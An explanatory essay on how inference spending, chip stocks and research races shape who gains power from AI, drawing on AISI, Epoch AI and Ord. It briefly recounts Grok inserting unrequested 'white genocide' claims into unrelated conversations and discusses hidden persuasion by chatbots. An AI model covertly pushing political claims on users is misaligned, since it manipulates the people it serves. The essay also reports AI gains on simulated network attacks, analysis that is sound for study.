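| 0.1% | about 10,900 | 28 |
| 0.01% | about 1,900 | 5 |

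With the least accurate software, the ministry's employees are overwhelmed. With the second program they can check everything, and switching to the third would only save salaries. The threshold is an error rate of about 0.2%, but it depends on staff size. A ministry with 253 employees could manage with the least accurate software, so a large police state can make do with worse AI than a small one.

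These numbers are invented, and governments rarely publish the real ones, but there is evidence of attempts. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that used OpenAI's models to help design systems for monitoring social media. People can make such systems less useful by writing in code words, and the government may then need better software. If people encrypt their messages, better software doesn't help unless the government can get the text some other way.

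Fraud may require only AI that can write fluent messages and pass as a believable stranger. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* describes a gang in Cambodia that ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia, using both chatbots and human operators to keep conversations going. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that another network, also apparently in Cambodia, was trying to make its existing methods faster and less prone to error. Neither task obviously requires a frontier model. But these cases don't show how many more victims the scammers gained by using AI, so the evidence that good enough AI suffices is weaker for fraud than for persuasion.

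Fraud also becomes a contest more easily, because potential victims can use AI too. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. People who show suspicious messages to a chatbot may be much harder to fool than those who don't. Better chatbots make them harder still to fool, but don't protect people who never ask.

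### Who gains from adequate tools

Even when everyone has adequate AI, power may stay concentrated, because the AI is most useful to those who already have something to use it on. A dissident can download the same message-sorting software as a government ministry, but doesn't have the ministry's access to 10 million private messages.

In persuasion, too, reach can matter more than the size of the effect on each person. If a company with 100 million chatbot users achieved the 1-percentage-point shift that Velez and colleagues estimated for hidden persuasion, it would change a million people's position. A campaign that drew a million voters into an openly persuasive conversation and moved them by 21 points would change only 210,000. But the true effect of hidden persuasion may be zero, and a company that tried it would risk discovery. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025, Grok began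 inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, where users could hardly miss them.

Companies that supply AI can also influence politics openly. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could decide which positions its models will argue for. If both sides of a campaign rent the same model, the developer could favor one side by making the model refuse to help the other. The refused side would then need an adequate open-weight model.

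Small organizations still gain something from AI. The canvassers in the fundraising experiment earned £140 an hour, more than many small charities could pay. These charities can now afford an AI fundraiser that is more effective than any of those canvassers, at least in writing, but they still have to find people willing to talk to it.

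## How spending more on the same model buys more capability

In the persuasion experiments, a small model matched a far larger one by drafting many replies at each turn and sending the most promising one. This is a form of inference scaling, which means using more compute to run a trained model in order to get better results. If money can buy better results this way, two people who use the same model may get very different levels of capability from it, depending on what they spend.

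The extra compute can go into one long attempt, in which the model plans, tests its ideas and corrects its mistakes. It can also go into many separate attempts at the same problem, with some way of picking the best.

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p and fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so its chance of at least one success is

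1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 1%, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Reaching 95% takes about 3/p attempts when p is small, so a model that is a tenth as likely to succeed per attempt needs ten times as many attempts.

Real problems vary in difficulty. Imagine a set with equal numbers of problems that a model solves 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of the time. With 10 attempts at each problem, it solves 19% of the set, with 100 attempts 43%, and with 1,000 attempts 68%. Each tenfold increase adds about 25 percentage points because the model then solves most of the next-hardest group. More attempts don't help with problems the model can never solve. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave one family of small models 10,000 attempts at each problem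 in a programming contest set, and the models solved none.

With enough attempts, a weaker model can solve more problems than a stronger one solves in a single attempt. A DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software problems with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250. The best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model also fixed more of the problems than one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for about a fifth of the price.

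### Why repeated attempts need a check

A problem counts as fixed in the 56% figure if any of the 250 attempts passed the software's automatic tests. Without those tests, someone would have to search the 250 attempts for a good repair.

Brown and colleagues measured how much the lack of an automatic check matters on mathematics problems. With 100 attempts per problem, a small Llama model produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 attempts, to 98.4%. The researchers then chose a single answer to each problem, either by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of chosen answers that were right from 40.5% to only 41.4% at best, because neither method could reliably pick out the right answers the model had produced.

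A check that sometimes accepts wrong answers also limits the benefit of paying for more attempts. Suppose a model is right 1% of the time, and the check accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. An accepted answer then has about a 50% chance of being right, however many attempts the user pays for. With the same check, a model that is right half the time would have about 99% of its accepted answers right.

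Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this limits accuracy at any budget. They also found that weaker models' wrong programs pass tests more often, which *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirmed on three sets of programming problems. If accepting a wrong answer does harm, the best number of attempts is often fewer than ten.

Spending more can therefore make up for a weaker model mainly where checking answers is easy and accurate. A computer can check a formal proof, and a burglar can see whether the safe has opened. But someone who asks whether to merge two companies can't check a thousand answers, and may not know which was right even years later.

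### The AI Security Institute's experiments

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much models gain from larger token budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each run had a limit of between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the test. When a run exceeded the model's context window, the model summarized its earlier work and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, the researchers told it how each answer had scored, and in the other half, only that they had saved the answer.

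They compared the results at these budgets with those at the largest budget that evaluators usually allow:

| Test | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget in tokens | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
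| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software tests are weak evidence of how much spending more helps, because the budget less than doubled. On HealthBench, the budget grew about 600-fold and the models still hardly improved. Feedback made a large difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where models gained 15.5 points when they were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 without that feedback.

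HealthBench consists of medical conversations, which a grader scores against criteria written by doctors. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same budget into ten shorter runs and counted only the one the grader scored highest, the share of cases in which models scored above a set mark rose from 50% to 78%. So the models could often write a better answer, but longer runs didn't reliably produce one. A patient who asks ten times has no such grader to pick the best reply. McFadyen and colleagues caution that the plateau may reflect the grader or their setup rather than a limit of the models.

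In hacking, where a model can see whether an attack has worked, the gains were much larger. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens used, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. The imaginary set of problems above behaves the same way. AISI also found that going from 10 to 100 million tokens raised models' progress through simulated network attacks by up to 59%, and that the person running them needed no particular technical skill. However, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found no meaningful gain from extra spending when models investigated an attack instead of carrying one out.

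AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the gains in time horizons at an 80% success rate, rather than METR's 50%. For the best models, the horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so the frontier appeared to advance about 60% faster over the past year when AISI measured it at 50 million tokens. Models that perform similarly on a small budget can differ greatly on a large one, which makes a lead worth more to users who can spend heavily.

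Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI fitted a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens from the model. AISI's rounded examples increase faster than that, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. Either way, a small token budget rules out the longest tasks first. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

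### Ord's argument that equal access is ending

If a model's answers improve with the compute used for each one, people with more money can buy better answers. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares earlier AI to Coca-Cola, which Andy Warhol said was the same for the president as for everyone else, no matter how much they could spend. Ord argues that about a dollar a day used to buy anyone the same quality of help. OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference compute.

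Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of spending, in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

By this rule, spending 100 times as much on running a model raises its capability about as much as training it with 25 times as much compute. A user whose model was trained with a tenth of the compute would need about 27 times as much inference compute to make up for it.

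In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the idea on published scores and found that a model with a tenth of the training compute needed about 25 times as much inference compute to match a score. This is almost exactly what Ord's rule predicts, though the token counts given for one science test imply a factor of only 14. But models with more training scored higher at every inference budget, and all models' scores eventually levelled off. In Ord's example, a 10,000-fold increase in inference makes a model perform as if it had 1,000 times its actual training compute, but these limits probably make that unachievable for most tasks.

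### What small and large budgets buy

Access is still equal in one respect, because a more expensive subscription buys more use of the same model rather than a better one. Anthropic's Pro plan includes Claude Fable 5.2, the highest-scoring model in early December 2026, and costs $20 a month, according to AI Toolbox, a company that sells add-ons for chatbots. The $200 plan offers the same model with ten times the weekly usage.

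Developers pay by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes, but only $0.20 per million for stored text that it reads again. Rereading makes up most of a long attempt. Suppose an attempt uses 50 million tokens, of which 48 million are rereading, 1.5 million are new text and half a million are the model's own writing. It costs about $42. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a reliable check exists, the results are as follows:

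| Budget | Attempts | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| $42 | 1 | 1% |
| $420 | 10 | 10% |
| $4,200 | 100 | 63% |
| $12,600 | 300 | 95% |

Few individuals would spend $12,600 on one problem, but many companies would if the answer were valuable enough. A large customer can also run the attempts in parallel and pay double for a mode up to 2.5 times as fast.

Extra spending usually brings a smaller improvement on everyday work. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort settings, which control how much the model writes before it finishes. At the highest setting, the model wrote 11 times as much as at the lowest and scored 66 on a general index, up from 58. Gaining the last point raised the cost per task by 38%.

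The choice of setting can matter more than the choice of model. The Decoder reports a test in which models did office tasks and received chess-style ratings. Claude Opus 5 scored 1720 at its maximum setting and 1470 at medium, a gap that means output from the maximum setting should win about 81% of comparisons with output from the medium setting. Claude Fable 5, a more expensive model, scored between the two at 1574.

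### Epoch AI's reply that prices fall fast

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the cost Ord identified is real but probably won't last. The price of any given ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, as chips get cheaper, smaller models learn from larger ones and models need fewer tokens to reach an answer. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath's problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

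Epoch AI gives the example of a job that costs $50,000 when the first AI capable of it does the work. If the price falls tenfold each year, the job costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. Epoch AI adds that the trend could slow, since very small models may never be able to do complex work. The trend may also be slower than it looks, because cheap models that learn from larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice.

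Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that, among the best-value models, the price of achieving a fixed score on science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Meanwhile, the price of running the newest frontier models on those tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Epoch AI is therefore right that prices fall for someone who wants today's ability next year, but Ord is also right that they rise for someone who always wants the best model.

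Both trends continued in 2026. Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, mainly because its output was about 1.7 times as long. Opus 5 outscored Fable 5 on the office tasks even at a setting that cost $10.41 a task instead of $22.30.

### When a rich user's advantage lasts

If a task has a fixed threshold, falling prices eventually remove the advantage of spending more. Someone with $50 could afford Epoch AI's $50,000 job after three years if prices fell tenfold a year, or after a little over four years if they fell fivefold a year.

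Falling prices don't help in the same way when winning depends on rank. Suppose two firms use the same model to design the fastest program for some calculation, and only the faster program wins the contract. Each firm makes many attempts and submits its best. Every attempt by either firm is equally likely to be the fastest, so a firm's chance of winning is its share of the attempts, as in Tullock's formula with r = 1. A firm with ten times as many attempts as its rival wins about ten times in eleven. Cheaper tokens don't change those odds, because both firms can increase their attempts by the same proportion. The poorer firm catches up only if the program reaches a speed that nobody can improve on.

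In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove this result and compare it with how real AI agents behave on open-ended problems such as packing shapes or speeding up code. Given up to 100 million tokens, four agents improved faster at first than repeated fresh attempts would have, then more slowly. On one packing problem, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions gave better results than either one long session or ten short ones.

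A rich user who puts everything into one long session may therefore waste much of the money. But someone with ten times the budget can always repeat the poorer user's whole procedure ten times and submit the best result, so their chance of winning can be at least ten in eleven. This requires a way to score each result. Without one, as with the medical advice, the richer user may produce the best answer but submit a different one.

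Spending more on models doesn't guarantee that they will beat people, either. In a programming contest that Liu and colleagues studied, the ten best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook both agents in the comparison.

In work that can be checked and involves no rival, such as proving theorems, a rich user also stays ahead as prices fall, through the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe. This advantage lasts as long as there are harder theorems worth proving and the model can make progress on them.

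### Whether costly inference makes open weights less valuable

Ord concludes that open-weight models would lose value if they needed vast amounts of inference compute. Downloading the weights saves the user the cost of training, but not the cost of running the model. For the same reason, a thief who stole a closed model's weights would gain less. Leicht, in *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, applies the argument to countries. A government that plans to import models instead of building them still needs data centers, because the models can't run without chips.

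Having to pay for inference doesn't make open-weight models worse value than closed ones, because closed models' customers also pay for it through the price of each token. As of spring 2026, DeepSeek's price for V4 Pro's output was less than a tenth of what Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2's. *The Price of Progress* found that in November 2025, open-weight models offered many of the best deals at low and middle prices, while closed models mostly held the top scores. For a task whose results can be checked reliably, ten attempts with a cheap open-weight model may be worth more than one with the best closed model.

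Open weights give a government less independence when inference is expensive, because one with too few chips has to rent computers. But if a provider refuses to rent to it, the government can run the same weights on another provider's computers.

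## How a stock of chips sets the amount of AI labour

Compute that could pay for a hundred attempts at one problem could instead pay for one attempt at each of a hundred problems, and then it works like a larger staff. An actor's AI labour is the number of copies of a model it can run at once, multiplied by what each copy gets done. The number of copies is

copies = compute available / compute per running copy.

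If a company's chips perform 10²⁰ operations a second and each copy of its model needs 10¹³ to write at a useful speed, the company can run 10 million copies at once. It can double that number by doubling its chips, or by finding a model that does the same work with half the compute. It can also run fewer copies at a higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected a leading company to have about a million copies thinking 50 times as fast as a person by the end of 2027, using 6% of its compute. The same chips could run many more copies at a lower speed.

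The numbers are so large because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expects the hardware that trains a model to be able to run millions of copies.

### From chips to workers

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* does this calculation for autumn 2025. OpenAI then had the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit for comparing AI chips, and used 44% of that capacity to run models. Since chips reach only part of their rated speed, this was enough for about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so OpenAI could generate between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate based on the number of messages ChatGPT sends was 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion.

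Turning tokens into workers is harder, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as a day's work:

| Basis for comparison | One person's working day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 used on METR's software tasks | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Operations in a human brain | 10¹⁵ per second | about 100,000 |

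Epoch AI combined the first two rows into an estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Most of that uncertainty comes from factors other than the number of chips. The number of tokens in a day's work varies by a factor of 33, while Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's total stock is only 800,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Model size and the share of the chips' rated speed that the model can use could each change the result about sixfold.

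*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) similarly estimates how many agents could run on the AI chips that manufacturers can produce from 2025 through 2027. It calculates the number of chips from projected shipments of the fast memory each one needs, then multiplies by the number of agents a chip can run. The chips could run 33 to 171 million agents if the agents use today's most capable models. Working day and night, these agents would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. If the same chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, they could support about 1.9 billion agents, 11 to 58 times as many.

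### More chips or a better model

Suppose one company has 100,000 chips and the newest model, which completes a task in one hour on one chip. Its rival has 500,000 chips and an older model that takes two hours. The first company completes 100,000 tasks an hour and the rival 250,000, so the rival does 2.5 times as much work with the worse model. If the older model can't do the task at all, the rival can't complete any of this work, even with 500,000 chips.

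Many tasks are in between, because the older model can do them but usually fails. Suppose the older model fails 1% of steps and the newer one 0.5%, and both use the same compute per attempt. Each company repeats a task until it succeeds, and can tell when it has. The rival with the older model still has five times the chips.

| Steps in the task | Older model succeeds | Newer model succeeds | Rival's output compared with the first company's |
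|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 50% | 71% | 3.5 times |
| 320 | 4% | 20% | equal |
| 700 | 0.09% | 3% | 0.15 times |

The rival's extra chips easily make up for its older model's mistakes on short tasks but not on long ones, even though the model occasionally completes one.

### Train once, deploy many

A developer pays for training once and can then run as many copies of the model as its chips allow. Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that twice the compute produces more than twice the output.

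Call the compute spent on training T and the compute spent on running the model I. The argument needs two assumptions. Twice as many copies do twice as much work, so output is proportional to I. And a developer that trains its model with x times less compute can still get the same output by spending x^c times as much on running it. If it cut training all the way to one unit, it would need I·T^c to run the model. Output is therefore proportional to

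I × T^c.

Epoch AI estimates that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, a developer that doubles both kinds of compute has twice as many copies, each twice as productive, and so gets four times the output.

Concentration is favored when output grows faster than compute. With c at 1, output grows with the square of compute, so if every company trains its own model, one with ten times the compute of each of ten rivals produces a hundred times as much as any one of them and ten times as much as all ten together. If the rivals instead download an open-weight model as good as the large company's, they can use all their compute to run it, and together they produce at least as much as the large company.

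The returns also stop increasing at some point. Epoch AI notes that developers can usually trade computing used for training against computing used to run the model only over a few factors of ten, and that beyond some amount of training a model no longer gets meaningfully better at a given task. After that, doubling the chips only doubles the work.

### Who has the chips

In January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

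Most of the companies that own these chips also rent them out or use them for other things. Google, for example, uses its chips to serve cloud customers and choose advertisements as well as to train Gemini, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains. Together with xAI, they used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

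Spending on AI infrastructure is rising fast. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts American investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. Domestic production replaces only a small share of foreign chips so far. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How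 far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce roughly 4% as much compute as Nvidia.

### One of China's largest data centers

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the compute at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. They identified which buildings were running by looking for blurred fan blades, and used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips the company would probably have installed at the time.

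Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site holds about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. Together they are equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000), or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data center in the world. Epoch AI projects that the Huawei site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

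The chips explain much of the difference. A 910C does about three-quarters of the work of an H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 do 2.5 times as much as an H100. China is much less short of buildings and electricity than of chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data center capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States. The national gap in AI compute is also smaller than the two sites suggest, since China has received about a seventh as much as the United States since 2022, rather than a fourteenth.

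A model that needs less compute could make up for a gap of this size in some work. If Huawei's chips ran V4 Pro as efficiently as Nvidia's do, then by Li and Bye's figures Horinger could run about as many copies of it as Colossus 2 could of a frontier model, and perhaps four times as many. The two sites would then supply similar amounts of labour for any job that V4 Pro does well enough. But publishing a model's weights removes only the leader's advantage in models, not its advantage in chips. SpaceX can download V4 Pro too, and would run 14 times as many copies of it as Huawei.

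### When more labour adds little

Some uses of power need hardly any compute. At 200 tokens a message, the imaginary ministry that collects 10 million messages a day would have to process about 2 billion tokens a day. Based on Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5, a model of that size could process them all on roughly 10 to 60 H100s. A ministry with 80,000 H100s could process no more messages, because the smaller number is already enough for every message collected.

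Where there is plenty to do, the part that AI can't do sets the limit. If a fifth of a project needs people, the project can never go more than five times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. In general, if a share s of the work can't be automated and AI does the rest n times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

| AI's speed on its share of the work | Speed-up if a fifth needs people | Speed-up if a tenth needs people |
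|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 times | 5.0 | 9.9 |

An actor whose AI can do four-fifths of the work finishes only slightly sooner at 1,000 times human speed than at 100 times. A rival whose better model can do nine-tenths of the work finishes sooner than either, even at 10 times human speed. So once an actor has a lot of AI labour, a better model may be worth more than another tenfold increase in chips. Neither helps if the remaining work is waiting for a court ruling or for a crop to grow.

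In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch AI also warns that even millions of automated researchers could be held back by the difficulty of splitting up a problem and combining the results. OpenAI's researchers are already using much more AI labour, which Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values at the prices outside customers pay. That measures how much labour they use, which may grow much faster than their discoveries.

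### Losing access and falling behind

An actor that rents its chips can lose its AI labour as soon as the owner withdraws them. Anthropic, for example, runs models on Colossus 1, a data center owned by its competitor SpaceX, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also notes that US rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips outside China. This gives them access to more AI labour than China's own stock could supply, but only while the US government and the cloud companies allow it. Renters are also exposed to rising prices. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage will make frontier models more expensive and push everyday users toward smaller ones.

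Cutting off an owner's supply of new chips takes longer to have an effect, because the chips it already has keep working. But those chips soon make up a smaller share of the world's total. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Old chips' share of the capacity to run agents falls even faster than their share of raw compute, because newer chips are better suited to that work. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. An actor that had a tenth of the capacity for running agents and bought no chips that year would have ended it with about 2%.

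More efficient models let old chips do more work than when they were new. An owner that stops buying chips can therefore do more of the same work each year, even as its share of the world's AI labour shrinks. The smaller share doesn't hurt a ministry that uses AI to read messages, but it puts a trading firm at a disadvantage if its competitors keep buying.

Catching up again takes more than money. Makers of AI chips depend on a small supply of specialized parts, and Epoch AI finds that four chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. Yu (2026) reports in *SpaceX pushes AI scaling into industrial realm* that power equipment is becoming the limiting factor. Local opposition can also stop a project. In a Gallup survey cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area. Huawei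 has needed about two years to take a building at Horinger from first walls to full operation, several times as long as open-weight developers usually take to match a frontier model.

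## Races for discoveries and patents

A company that invents a drug a day after its rival may get nothing for years of work, because only one of them can have the patent. Scientists also give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first. A follower in AI can therefore lose in research even if its AI could make every discovery the leader's could.

### What a head start is worth

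The standard model of such races, from Loury (1979) and Lee and Wilde (1980), treats discovery as a matter of luck. A contestant has the same chance of succeeding this week as it had in its first week, however long it has been working. If one contestant succeeds at rate a and its rival at rate b, the chance that the rival comes second is

a / (a + b).

This is Tullock's formula with r = 1 and speed as the input, so a contestant that works twice as fast as its rival has a two-in-three chance of winning.

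As Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, nobody can pull ahead in this model, because past work doesn't bring the discovery any closer. A contestant can still gain by starting earlier, though. Suppose two companies need a certain level of AI to attack a problem, and one reaches it three months before the other. The leader may solve the problem before the follower can start. If it doesn't, they have equal chances from then on. If each company needs time T on average to solve the problem and the head start is h, the leader wins with probability

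1 − ½e^(−h/T).

For a problem that takes a year on average, that is 61%. For one that takes a month, it is 97.5%. The same three months are worth much more when research is fast, even against several rivals or a faster one:

| Average time the leader needs | Leader's chance against one equal rival | Against nine equal rivals | Against one rival five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 61% | 30% | 35% |
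| 3 months | 82% | 67% | 69% |
| 1 month | 97.5% | 96% | 96% |

A rival with five times as many chips as the leader might work five times as fast. It would probably win on a problem that takes the leader a year, but would almost always lose on one that takes the leader a month.

This calculation assumes that the follower can do nothing until its AI reaches the required level. If its older model can already do the work at a tenth of the speed, the leader's chance of winning on the month-long problem falls from 97.5% to 89%. The calculation also assumes that the lead stays at three months. The odds depend only on the lead divided by the research time (h/T), so they don't change if both shrink at the same rate. On Epoch AI's figures, the average lag of open-weight models has stayed at three to four months since 2023. If it stays there while AI makes research much faster, leaders should win more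 of these races.

### How a small lead can end a race

In most real research, past work helps. Fudenberg and colleagues studied a race in which a firm's chance of success rises with its experience, and found that even a tiny lead can make the rival drop out at once.

Suppose a patent is worth $1 million and the research costs $600,000 to complete. A firm with no rival expects to make $400,000. Two evenly matched firms each have a 50% chance at the patent, worth $500,000, so each expects to lose $100,000, and one of them has to give up. As both gain experience, the leader is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. It won't quit after that, so the follower must. A follower that foresees this never starts, even if its chance of winning would have been almost as good as the leader's.

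The argument fails if both firms can expect a profit, or if the follower can overtake the leader. In research with two stages, for example, a lucky follower may finish the first stage before the leader, so it has a reason to stay in the race.

A follower may also catch up before the leader notices. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a race in which each firm learns of its rival's progress one period late. Each firm can work at normal speed, or at double speed for more than twice the cost. A follower one step behind sometimes keeps racing, but one that is two or more steps behind gives up. The sooner firms learn of each other's progress, the smaller the gap at which the follower gives up.

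Contests between AI companies to solve mathematical problems seem to fit these conditions poorly. The companies seldom announce what their internal models are working on, and an attempt may cost little compared with the prize. If the research in the example cost $100,000 instead of $600,000, both firms would expect a profit and the follower would stay in the race. A small lead is more likely to drive rivals away from a new drug, since clinical trials are expensive and companies usually have to register them publicly.

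### How much the second team keeps

Both models assume that the loser gets nothing. Hill and Stein (2025) tested this assumption in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* by studying biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require these biologists to upload each structure to a public database, which keeps it hidden until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If two teams uploaded the same or a very similar protein before either structure became public, each must have finished without seeing the other's result. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

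In one race, a team in Leiden collected its data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team uploaded its structure a week before the Leiden team did, and the database released Irvine's structure two months before Leiden's. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and Leiden's in a less prominent journal. Over the next five years, other papers cited Irvine's 52 times and Leiden's 39 times.

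On average, the losing paper received 21% fewer citations than the winning one, or 44% of the two papers' combined total. It was also about 20% less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals. Winning teams came from highly ranked universities slightly more often, but adjusting for such differences hardly changed the estimates. The biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected a much larger gap, with the losing paper getting 59% fewer citations.

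Reputation also affected credit. A prominent laboratory that beat a little-known one received 65% of the citations, but a little-known laboratory that beat a prominent one received only 46%, less than its rival. If the same holds for AI, a famous company may get more credit than a startup that beat it.

Scientists have been making the same discoveries at nearly the same time for centuries. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 cases in which several people had made the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, for instance. When a rival is close behind, the world gets the discovery only a little sooner than it would have without the winner.

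The 44% share applies only to teams that had already finished when they lost. Hill and Stein found that top journals rarely, if ever, accepted a paper submitted after a competitor had published the result. Teams that lost before uploading took 1.4 years longer to upload than teams that lost afterwards, and they tended to broaden their papers to cover what the protein does. If a problem takes a month to solve, a follower three months behind will usually not have started when the leader publishes. The follower then has no finished work to get credit for, so science comes closer to winner-take-all when research is fast.

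Work that loses a race may be worth less in mathematics than in biology. Hill and Stein suggest that a losing experiment may still have some value because it confirms the winner's result. Once there is a correct proof, a second one is less useful unless it uses a new idea.

### The AI proofs of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic solved many of the most famous open problems in mathematics within weeks of each other. On September 8, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the proof shows the equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up". *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026) reports that OpenAI put thousands of agents on the problem.

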